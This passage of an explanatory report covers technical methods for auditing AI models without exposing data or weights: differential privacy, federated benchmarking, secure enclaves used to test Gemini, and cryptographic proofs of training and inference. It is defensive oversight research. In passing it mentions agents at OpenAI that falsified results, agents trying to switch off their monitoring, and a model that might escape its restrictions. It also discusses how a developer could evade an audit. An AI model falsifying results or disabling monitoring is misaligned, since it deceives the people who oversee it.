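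The noise needed also depends on the query's sensitivity, the most that one record can change the true answer. One common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft* gives the rule:

scale of the noise = sensitivity / ε.

One record changes a count by at most 1, so a count has a sensitivity of 1. At ε = 0.1, the noise scale is 1/0.1 = 10. Half of all answers will be within about 7 of the true count, and 95 per cent will be within 30.

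An auditor who could repeat the query indefinitely could average out the noise. The privacy budget prevents this by capping the total ε. The simplest accounting rule adds up the ε of each query, so a budget of 1 allows ten queries at 0.1 each. The table shows what an auditor would receive from one of these queries.

| True count | Range of 95 per cent of answers |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 999,970 to 1,000,030 |
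| 1,000 | 970 to 1,030 |
| 20 | −10 to 50 |
| 5 | −25 to 35 |
| 0 | −30 to 30 |

The noise hardly affects the large counts, but it swamps the count of an item that appears five times. The reported count for that item will be zero or less about 30 per cent of the time, and an item that is absent will get a count of five or more just as often. More sophisticated analysis of the answer would not help because, by the definition above, five extra records can make any answer at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely, which is weak evidence.

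The auditor could instead use the whole budget on one count. At ε = 1 the scale of the noise falls to 1, and 95 per cent of answers are within 3 of the true count, so a count of five would usually be distinguishable from zero. But the auditor would have to pick the right item the first time, because no budget would be left for a follow-up query.

### Why rare items disappear

Differential privacy suits audits of averages and totals, such as how often a model refuses requests or whether it treats two groups differently. But a safety auditor is often looking for something rare, such as a few documents on making a pathogen, a handful of planted texts, or the one conversation in which a model helped an attacker. Differential privacy hides whether any particular record is present, which is often what the auditor wants to know. A larger privacy budget makes rare items easier to find by weakening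 that protection.

EleutherAI's search for "subtilis" returned 0.01 per cent of the dataset, or about 20 documents. With noise of scale 10, the evaluator could not have reliably distinguished that count from zero, even though that search was the most accurate of the three.

The owner can also refuse to publish results for small groups. LinkedIn's labour-market reports, described in *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn's Labor Market Insights at Scale* (2020), showed only results with large enough counts, so the company released fewer reports.

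Counts from chatbot logs would need more noise than in the worked example, because one person may have many conversations. If a user could contribute up to 50 conversations to a count, hiding that user's presence would raise the sensitivity to 50 and the noise scale to 500. An auditor could then be confident that an item was in the logs only if it appeared in well over a thousand conversations.

According to OpenMined's guide, PySyft has no built-in differential privacy, so the owner and the researcher add other software for it and must both make sure that they use the privacy budget properly. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* describes another LinkedIn system, which keeps a separate budget for each analyst and assumes that analysts do not collude. Auditors on the same team share their results, so they would need a joint budget.

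Not all training data needs differential privacy. OpenMined advises against it for small datasets and for work where noise could cause a dangerous error, and considers it unnecessary for public data. A developer could give exact counts of web pages about pathogens and add noise only to results from personal records. User logs are harder to handle because the rare conversations that auditors most need to find are stored with users' most sensitive details. For these logs, a trusted reviewer who checks exact results, as EleutherAI did, may be more useful than noise.

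### The same test at many hospitals

In a federated audit, several organisations run the same calculation on their own data and send out only the results. Medicine offers a well-developed example in MedPerf, a platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons that tests medical AI models on hospitals' private data. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe how it works:

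1. A committee, which may include doctors, patients and regulators, defines the medical task and how to score it.
2. Each hospital converts its data to a common format and checks it.
3. Developers package their models so that they will run on any hospital's computers.
4. Each hospital downloads the models and runs them on its own data.
5. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them.

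A competition to outline brain tumours on scans used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) found that the models did well on average but much worse at some hospitals. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of a model that reached 95 per cent accuracy at one institution and 63 per cent at another, a gap that testing only at the first would have missed.

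MedPerf keeps patients' data in place and sends the model out to it. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a different risk, and frontier developers would not want to send their weights to dozens of sites. An auditor could instead send one program to several developers to run on their own logs, for example to count how often AI agents had tried to switch off their monitoring. The developers would first have to agree on a common log format and on what counts as an attempt.

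Companies might also object to being compared. Wagh and colleagues describe secret sharing, a way to reveal only the total. Each company splits its number into three random-looking parts and sends each part to a different computer. A company with 12 incidents might send 40, −70 and 42. Each computer adds up the parts it receives from all the companies, and adding the three sums gives the industry total. None of the computers can reconstruct any company's figure as long as they do not pool the individual parts.

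This might persuade more companies to take part, but a safety auditor would lose MedPerf's most useful finding, that some sites did much worse than others. A reassuring total could hide a serious problem at one company.

### What the owner still controls

Remote auditors have to know in advance what to ask. In the EleutherAI demonstration, the evaluator searched for named microbes. The researchers who visited OpenAI did not notice that agents had falsified results until they had read more of the agents' transcripts. A remote auditor working with mock data is less likely to find such a surprise, because the owner has no reason to put one in the mock data. The auditor could send a more exploratory program, such as one that sorts documents by topic and returns a sample from each group, but the owner would then have more material to review and more reason to refuse.

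The owner also sees the questions, because it has to read the code before running it. It can therefore learn what the auditor suspects and clean up only those parts of the data. Some search terms may be sensitive too, such as a government's list of the pathogen research it considers most dangerous. Hiding them from the owner requires additional technology, such as the secure enclaves that Google DeepMind (2026) used to conceal test questions.

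Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's system had so far let owners refuse any query, and they propose laws requiring companies to accept important research. Until such laws exist, an auditor could at least ask for the right to publish refused queries, as Transluce did with refused requests at OpenAI.

OpenMined argues in a case study for the British government that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". The Christchurch Call audits support this for statistics about large groups, but they do not show that an owner has supplied the right data. A developer could leave out an embarrassing file, load a cleaned copy of the training set or alter the result before returning it. EleutherAI lists checks against this as future work, and Beers and Toner say that future versions could stop owners from deleting logs before an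 audit.

For now, an auditor can look for inconsistencies. If a model can recite a long passage from an obscure document, that document should probably be in the training set, and the size of the dataset should match what the developer has reported elsewhere. These checks may expose a careless omission, but a developer that deliberately removed a few files could pass them all. To rule that out, the auditor would need proof that the model's weights came from the dataset on the server, which a remote query does not provide.

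## Testing Google's Gemini inside a secure enclave

A remote query leaves the data with its owner, but the owner reads the auditor's code and controls the machine that runs it. In 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners tested a setup meant to keep each side's information hidden from the other. Two outside evaluators ran unpublished prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter commercial models, inside a secure enclave. The evaluators did not see the weights, and Google did not see the prompts or the answers.

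The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first evaluation and Singapore's AI safety institute ran the second, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Google announced the pilot in August. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. All 30 authors took part in the work or belong to organisations that did, and half list Google as an affiliation.

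### Why both sides wanted secrecy

Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined. Leaks can be accidental, because prompts sent through an API reach the developer's servers in readable form, and a mistake there could put them into the next model's training data. Developers sign contracts promising not to keep the prompts, but the evaluator can't easily check whether they comply.

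*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases like this, where each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. *TRUCE* (2024) considers having both sides give their secrets to a trusted third party. It also proposes an enclave, which would hide the model from the test's owner without requiring a trusted person to hold everything. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to matter most for very sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or government-run tests.

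### How an enclave works

The protection starts in the factory, where the chip maker burns unique secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a pair of keys from these numbers. It signs messages with the private key, which it never reveals. Anyone can check the signatures with the public key, and the maker publishes a certificate for each public key. A valid signature therefore shows that a message came from a genuine chip, unless the secrets have leaked or the maker has mishandled its certificates.

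The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a different key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software in the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk. Someone who inspected the memory or the disk would find only scrambled data.

Encryption does not stop the software inside the enclave from reading the data and sending it elsewhere, so each party needs to know exactly what software is running before it sends any secrets. It finds out in four stages.

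1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the next layer before handing over control. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program. A change of one character in a file produces a different hash.
2. **Attestation.** The processor signs a report containing the hashes.
3. **Comparison with a reproducible build.** The developers publish the source code in a form that gives everyone who builds it an identical file. Anyone can therefore work out what the hash should be. Without this, a user would know that the enclave was running some fixed program, but not which one.
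4. **Release.** Each party compares the reported hashes with the expected ones and sends its data only if they all match.

The report can be written as

*A* = Sign(*h*₁, …, *h*ₖ, *p*, *r*),

where *h*₁ to *h*ₖ are the hashes of the *k* layers. The number *r* is a random one chosen by the person checking, which shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one. The key *p* is a public key that the enclave creates when it starts. The checker uses it to set up an encrypted connection to that enclave. Without *p*, a dishonest operator could show the checker a genuine report and then divert the data to another machine.

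The enclave still requires some trust in the chip maker, which does not publish the code for the lowest layers, such as the processor's own firmware, so nobody else can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues think this adds little risk, because users already rely on the same company to vouch for the chip, and because every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard to target one of them. They say breaking the protection would take collusion between the chip maker and the company that runs the computer. A flaw in any layer of the software could also break it.

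### Hiding the code as well as the data

These steps protect a customer from the company that runs the computer, but an evaluation has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues explain how with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs only the name of the richer person and deletes everything. Once each has confirmed that the enclave is running that program, both can safely enter their balances.

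The millionaires can read the whole program, but an AI developer may not want an evaluator to read the code that runs its model, because the code reveals the design. The evaluator, in turn, may want to hide how it marks the answers. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list.

Most AI models are built from simple operations in open-source libraries, such as adding two blocks of numbers. The operations are public, but the order in which a developer combines them may be secret. Some operations, such as starting a server, can send data over a network, but adding numbers cannot. If the list of allowed operations contains only those that cannot send data out, a hidden program built entirely from them cannot do so either, and the other party can accept it without reading it.

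The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented machine, and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests a signed report on the enclave's software.
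4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each party can share a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with parts blacked out if it wishes.
6. Each reviews what it can see of the other's code, along with an attestation that the hidden parts use only approved operations. It then approves or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they have chosen.

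OpenMined's PySyft, which also handled the remote queries at EleutherAI, manages the submissions and approvals. A companion program, syft-restrict, checks the blacked-out code.

The approved list does not limit what the agreed result may contain, so the developer must still ensure that a long table of scores cannot leak fragments of the weights.

### From five rows of public data to Gemini

OpenMined first tried this kind of evaluation in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own. The institute supplied five rows from a public dataset of biology questions. The table compares this pilot with the one at Google.

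| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Test | Five rows of public biology questions | Two sets of unpublished prompts |
| Code that ran the model | Open to the outside researcher | Partly hidden |
| Location of the enclave | Microsoft's cloud | Google's cloud |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |

Beers and Toner concluded from the 2024 pilot that a government body and an AI company could share control of an evaluation, with each able to approve or refuse every computation. But neither side had anything to lose if the protection failed. The 2026 pilot was a harder test because Google's lawyers and security staff had to accept the risk to a commercial model.

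AVERI took its prompts from a reserve set, which no model had processed, of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, the consortium behind MedPerf. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test, decrypted the model's answers afterwards and had its own staff assess them. Singapore's institute used its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

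Trask and colleagues report neither scores nor the number of prompts, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about how safe Gemini is.

The weights did move during the evaluation, over an encrypted connection from Google to the enclave where the model ran. The evaluator never holds a copy under this arrangement, but the developer still has to let the whole model out of its usual storage, which could conflict with an egress limit. Even 80 gigabytes, the memory of the pilot's single Nvidia H100 processor, would take nearly two hours to send at 100 Mbit/s and more than seven days at 1 Mbit/s. A developer with a strict limit would probably need to put the enclave inside its own protected network.

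### What the evaluators took on trust

The approved list did not cover all of Gemini's code because some of it uses Google's own operations. Trask and colleagues judged that replacing these with open-source ones would take too much engineering for this project. The evaluators therefore could not inspect or automatically check every part of the program that handled their prompts, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. The model server exchanged data through a type of connection that works only within one machine, which offers some reassurance, but uninspected code could in principle open another connection. The pilot therefore could not fully justify the claim in the paper's abstract of "cryptographic guarantees" that the developer does not receive the prompts.

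The evaluators also could not fully verify the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy.

Google's role is a bigger weakness. It owned the model, ran the cloud that housed the enclave and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators therefore relied on Google to confirm that Google could not see their prompts. In the 2024 pilot, two companies that did not own the model did the checking. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this setup requires more trust in Google and plan to revisit it.

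The operator also has physical control of the machine, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the physical security of current enclaves is not designed for an untrusted operator. Researchers have published physical attacks that extract secret keys from the latest Intel and AMD enclaves. Both companies issued advisories, according to SecurityWeek, but SC Media reports that neither plans a fix. A company like Google would risk far more than it could gain by attacking its own machines to read a set of safety prompts, but two rival governments might judge the same risk differently.

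Neither evaluator could examine the weights, so they also had to trust that Google had loaded the model its customers use. They could have partly checked this by asking the enclave model and the public model the same harmless questions and comparing the answers, but a slightly altered model might pass this test.

Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves might one day make it safer to test a model's hacking skills. If the model tried to change its own weights or escape its restrictions, they write, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would require continuous measurement, but the procedure they describe measures each layer as it loads. They also warn that an administrator with a remote login could change the code after the enclave had issued its report. A model that gained similar control might do the same.

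### Linking an audit to the model people use

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show that a company's customers are using the model the auditor tested. The scheme, developed at the University of Cambridge, has three stages.

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer can make a compressed version inside one. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the two versions.
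2. The auditor and developer upload the test and the model in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. A public log stores the statement.
3. When the developer offers the model to the public, it loads the weights into another enclave, which stops if their hash differs from the one in the log. Each user can then obtain a signed statement that links an answer to the audited model and its score.

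The third stage would detect whether a developer had swapped in a different model after the audit, but it requires the developer to serve its customers from enclaves too. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for such a service, which would protect users' data, the model or both.

The signed statement proves that the compressed version came from the full model, but not that it behaves the same way. When Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, it scored 51.4 per cent on general knowledge, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model. They attribute the gap to lower numerical precision and a difference in how much text each version could process at once.

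These tests ran on ordinary processors because the enclaves did not support the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. The table gives the measured overhead.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, four cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, eight cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 |
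| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent. It cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary four-core set-up, mainly because it needed a larger machine, part of which the model could not use. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times, but their figure is for the ordinary four-core machine.

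Most of that extra cost disappears when the enclave includes a GPU, as in both of OpenMined's pilots. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's estimate that the protection slows an H100 by less than 5 per cent. The Cambridge prices are therefore a poor guide to the current cost of an audit, though the method of linking an audit to a public model does not depend on them.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. This would make a result harder to fake. But it would also make the weights and test questions more likely to leak, because one compromised enclave would be enough to expose them.

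### Looking inside the model

The evaluations of Gemini were black-box tests on a protected machine, so AVERI and Singapore's institute could not have used the white-box methods that sometimes helped auditors in experiments. An enclave could also support those methods, since the weights and activations are already inside it.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes an enclave architecture with a standard interface that would let an evaluator study a model's internal computations without reading its weights. A controlled exit would limit how much data could leave, so that nobody could collect enough activations to reconstruct the weights. According to the paper, the underlying enclaves are ready for use, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

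Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried part of the idea. Alejandro Tlaie, who wrote the 2025 paper with Farrell on secure evaluations, led the work and ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 processors. A tool from Britain's AI Security Institute copied out activations as each layer ran. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave slowed this kind of work by 33 to 38 per cent. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service, so they have an interest in showing that it's practical.

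The slowdown was larger than the usual 5 to 7 per cent because the tool has to interrupt the model at each layer. A GPU normally records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce one token and replays them as a single batch. With the interruptions, the main processor has to send the instructions one at a time. In an enclave, the two processors encrypt everything they exchange, so each extra message adds delay.

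The percentages leave out a larger delay, which comes from the tool itself. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds under normal conditions, 1.567 seconds with the tool but no enclave, and 2.168 seconds with both, nearly five times as long as normal. An auditor would face the tool's delay on any machine. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could reduce it by interrupting only the layers under study.

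This test also shows that an enclave can extend across several processors, which larger models will require. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s just to hold them. Trask and colleagues plan to connect many machines, each with its own protection. The report on the 2024 pilot warns that the timing of messages between processors may then reveal something about the model's design, even when nobody can read the messages.

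Enclaves could also hold logs, which raises the question of who should read them. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a proposal posted on an online forum, would have an open-source language model read them inside the enclave. A developer and an outsider could agree on what the model should look for, and attestation would confirm that nobody had changed it. This would limit what the auditor learns about users. But attestation shows only which model read the logs, not whether it read them correctly. The AI agents that helped METR's researchers at OpenAI made many errors that people had to catch by reading the transcripts themselves.

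### The time people spend

In the 2024 pilot, the participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the evaluation while everyone was on the same call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 per cent. The participants spent the rest reaching agreement, even though they were using a public model and five rows of data. The total excludes the time spent setting up the servers.

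Agreement takes longer when the secrets are real. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle to evaluations of this kind, ahead of computing costs. Participants in 2024 said they had to deal with too much technical detail, and asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. An icon could replace the routine checks on hashes, but evaluators would still have to decide, as AVERI did, whether to accept a developer's unreadable code.

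Trask and colleagues report that MLCommons's MedPerf project has also tested encrypted medical-imaging models in Google's enclaves, which reduces the risk that a hospital could copy a developer's model.

The US government has also begun to study the approach. In March 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. The work will use PySyft and inform voluntary standards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), which names no AI developer that has agreed to supply a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a broader gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

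## Proving facts about weights and data without showing them

The evaluators who tested Gemini in an enclave had to trust that Google had loaded the model its customers use. The evaluator who searched a dataset at EleutherAI could not tell whether any model had been trained on it. Both faced the identity problem, which is how to confirm that the weights or data under inspection belong to the model the developer trained and now uses. An auditor has to check that the training data produced the weights and that those weights produce the answers customers receive.

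Cryptography makes it possible to check these links while keeping the weights and data secret. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with ZKAudit, a system that combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs.

### Commitments

To commit to a file *m*, the developer picks a random number *s* and publishes

*c* = *H*(*s*, *m*),

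where *H* is a hash function like those that identify an enclave's software. Nobody can feasibly find a different file that gives the same *c*, so the developer cannot swap the file later. The random number keeps the contents secret. Without it, a newspaper could hash its own articles and look for matches in a developer's list.

A developer can commit to a whole training set by publishing a single string. The developer hashes the documents in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string remains. To show that a document belongs to the set, the developer reveals it along with one hash from each round. For a billion documents, that means about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. An auditor could pick random positions in the set and check that each document supplied is the one the developer committed to.

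An auditor on site can also check whether a weights file matches a commitment published months earlier. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since then, but not that the developer ever used it. Commitments to training data have the same limit, because a developer can just as easily commit to a cleaned dataset as to the one it trained on.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data gave a stated result, and reveals nothing else about the data. The developer proves that *y* = *F*(*x*, *w*), where *F* is the calculation, *x* the public input, *w* the secret data and *y* the result. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof, and a proof of a false statement has a negligible chance of being accepted.

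The developer first writes every step of the calculation as equations. For example, to show that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number, ZKAudit uses a remainder *r* that satisfies

2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*.

If *a* = 7 and *c* = 2, only *b* = 4 works.

A neural network needs an enormous number of such equations. Checking them one at a time would be slow and would expose the secret numbers, so the proof system combines them into polynomials, and the developer commits to those. A false step produces a different polynomial from the one required. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the checker can compare them at one random point. If there are *q* points to choose from, a false proof passes this check with probability at most *d*/*q*. With a degree of one billion and a realistic 10⁷⁶ points, that is about 1 in 10⁶⁷. Extra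 random numbers mixed into the polynomials stop the checker from learning anything from their values.

### What ZKAudit could do in 2024

ZKAudit first links the weights to the data, then answers questions about them:

1. The developer commits to every training example and publishes the commitments.
2. Public random numbers set the order of the examples, because a dishonest developer could plant hidden behaviour by choosing the order.
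3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model, and proves that each step followed the rules.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a question, written as a function of the data and weights.
6. The developer publishes the answer, with a proof that it came from the committed data and weights.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this on a small film recommender and on versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights. For the full-sized classifier, proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. Anyone could check the 9-kilobyte proof in 10 milliseconds. At the slowest setting, one pass through the 15,557 skin-disease images would take a single machine 59 days. The arithmetic needed for the proofs lowered the classifiers' accuracy by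 only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

They then ran several audits.

| Question | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a film suspiciously low? | Estimate its rank to within 5 percentage points from 600 samples | $0.42 |
| The same, more precisely | Estimate its rank to within 1 point from 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Do any training images resemble a copyright holder's? | Compare features of the images in a set of 1,020 flower pictures | $108 |
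| How would recommendations change with different inputs or settings? | Train the recommender twice and compare | $8,456 |

The sample sizes come from a standard formula, *n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance of exceeding it, here 10 per cent. Making the answer five times as precise takes 25 times as many samples and so 25 times as much work.

ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from the METR staff in its offices. It also does not protect against poisoned data, since a model can be trained correctly on tampered examples. The image classifiers started from public models, so the proofs covered only the last stage of training. An auditor asking about copyright would also need the earlier data.

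Proofs of training have not come close to frontier scale since. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work on making them practical beyond toy examples. One system it covers, Kaizen, took 882 seconds per training step for a network of 10 million weights, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

Liang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by proving how well the finished model does on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass. The researchers estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up timings for separate operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof might take longer. The developer sees the questions, so the auditor can use them only once. A good score also does not show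 what data the model learned from.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Researchers have made much faster progress on proving that particular weights produced an answer, because they only have to prove that the model ran correctly, not how it was trained. *ZKTorch* (2025) reported producing a proof for GPT-2 in about ten minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (September 2026) reached 70 billion weights in a single run by proving only a sample of the model's layers.

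Two systems published in November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic and its partners built one, FlashProve, which is described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg (2026) presents the other in *Sable*.

| System | Largest model in these tests | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | GPT-2, 117 million weights | 599 seconds | Not given | 12 seconds |
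| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.023 seconds per token (4,096 tokens) | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 0.009 seconds per token | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

An earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama 4 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve needs about nine seconds, though the hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable. The model uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token, which helps shorten the proving time.

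FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would need about 105,000 H100 processors to prove them all. But an auditor could pick 10,000 requests at random after the company had answered them. If each were 1,024 tokens long, one H100 could produce the proofs in about 26 hours. GPU time is therefore no longer the main obstacle to spot checks.

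The harder problem is that the proofs apply to a slightly different model from the one in use. Commercial services calculate with rounded decimals, and the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds them. Proof systems need exact results, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version gives a different most likely next token from the original 6.8 per cent of the time on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another. If these differences were independent, then even at the lower rate the two versions would match throughout a 100-token reply less than once in a thousand tries.

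This fits a test described by Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, in which none of 192 replies generated in the normal way matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest company could therefore fail the strict check on its ordinary replies. It could avoid this by giving customers the whole-number version, at some loss of quality. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 is 8.3 per cent worse than the original on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, though Sable's versions of two newer models came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two tests of knowledge and mathematics.

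FlashProve has other gaps that matter to auditors. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, while the agent transcripts at OpenAI often ran to millions. It hides the weights but not the architecture. By default, each proof covers only one token of the reply. An optional setting covers every token, but by a looser standard. Solberg, who built a competing system, adds that FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling that chatbots normally use to pick between likely words, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes. Sable checks both and handles 16,384 tokens, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits only open-weight models.

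Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Lean proof covers the protocol but not the fast program that checks FlashProve's proofs in practice, although the two gave the same results in every test. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve.

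### Checking a sample of the work

Another approach accepts small rounding differences and checks only part of the calculation. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the auditor checks *k* random pieces, the chance of missing every error is

(1 − σ)^*k*.

With 105 checks, a company that faked half the work would almost certainly be caught, but one that faked 1 per cent would escape detection about 35 per cent of the time.

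*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies this idea to models as companies run them in practice. Its default settings are meant to catch wholesale substitution, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, but a company could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that threshold to 10 per cent would require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proofs. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, so the method is still far from frontier scale.

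*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives up more certainty for speed. The developer commits to the model's internal calculations, then reveals a few random paths through them. This is much faster than a full proof, but each check reveals some of the weights, which a developer of a closed model might not accept.

### Re-running parts of the training

Proving how a model was trained still takes too much computation, but an auditor with access to the records can repeat some of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud call their version of this a "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer supplies the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training, and the auditor then applies three kinds of test.

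- **Repeating a segment.** The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer says it used, and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. It will not be identical, because of small differences between runs.
- **Testing memory.** A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. The auditor measures this as the model's average error on unseen texts minus its error on the text in question. The advantage should peak at the checkpoint that follows the text's claimed place in training.
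- **Fixing the order.** A hash of the whole dataset determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character changes both, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that leads to the same final model.

The memory and order tests together take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training when the auditor samples 1 per cent of the data. Repeating segments of the training requires additional computation.

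Choi and colleagues tried to fool these tests with a version of GPT-2 that they trained in 18 segments. The memory test caught invented checkpoints and showed when the developer had skipped data it claimed to have used. It could not detect undeclared data, because the auditor did not know which texts to test. Repeating the segment's training did detect it, even when the developer had added only 5 per cent computer code.

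But the auditor has to repeat the right segment. An auditor who picked two of the 18 at random would miss a single altered segment 89 per cent of the time. Large additions leave a visible jump between checkpoints that can guide the choice, but smaller ones may not. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet find copyright violations or inserted backdoors, which may involve only a few documents.

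It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Much of the training data doesn't exist until training is under way, so the developer can't commit to it in advance. This is a serious gap for frontier models, and METR's assessment at OpenAI concerns this kind of training.

The auditor must see the developer's data, weights and code, and needs hardware that can reproduce the training. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on an isolated cluster that both sides trust and sending only hashes to the auditor outside it, which would make it an in-place audit.

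### Comparing the audited model with the public one

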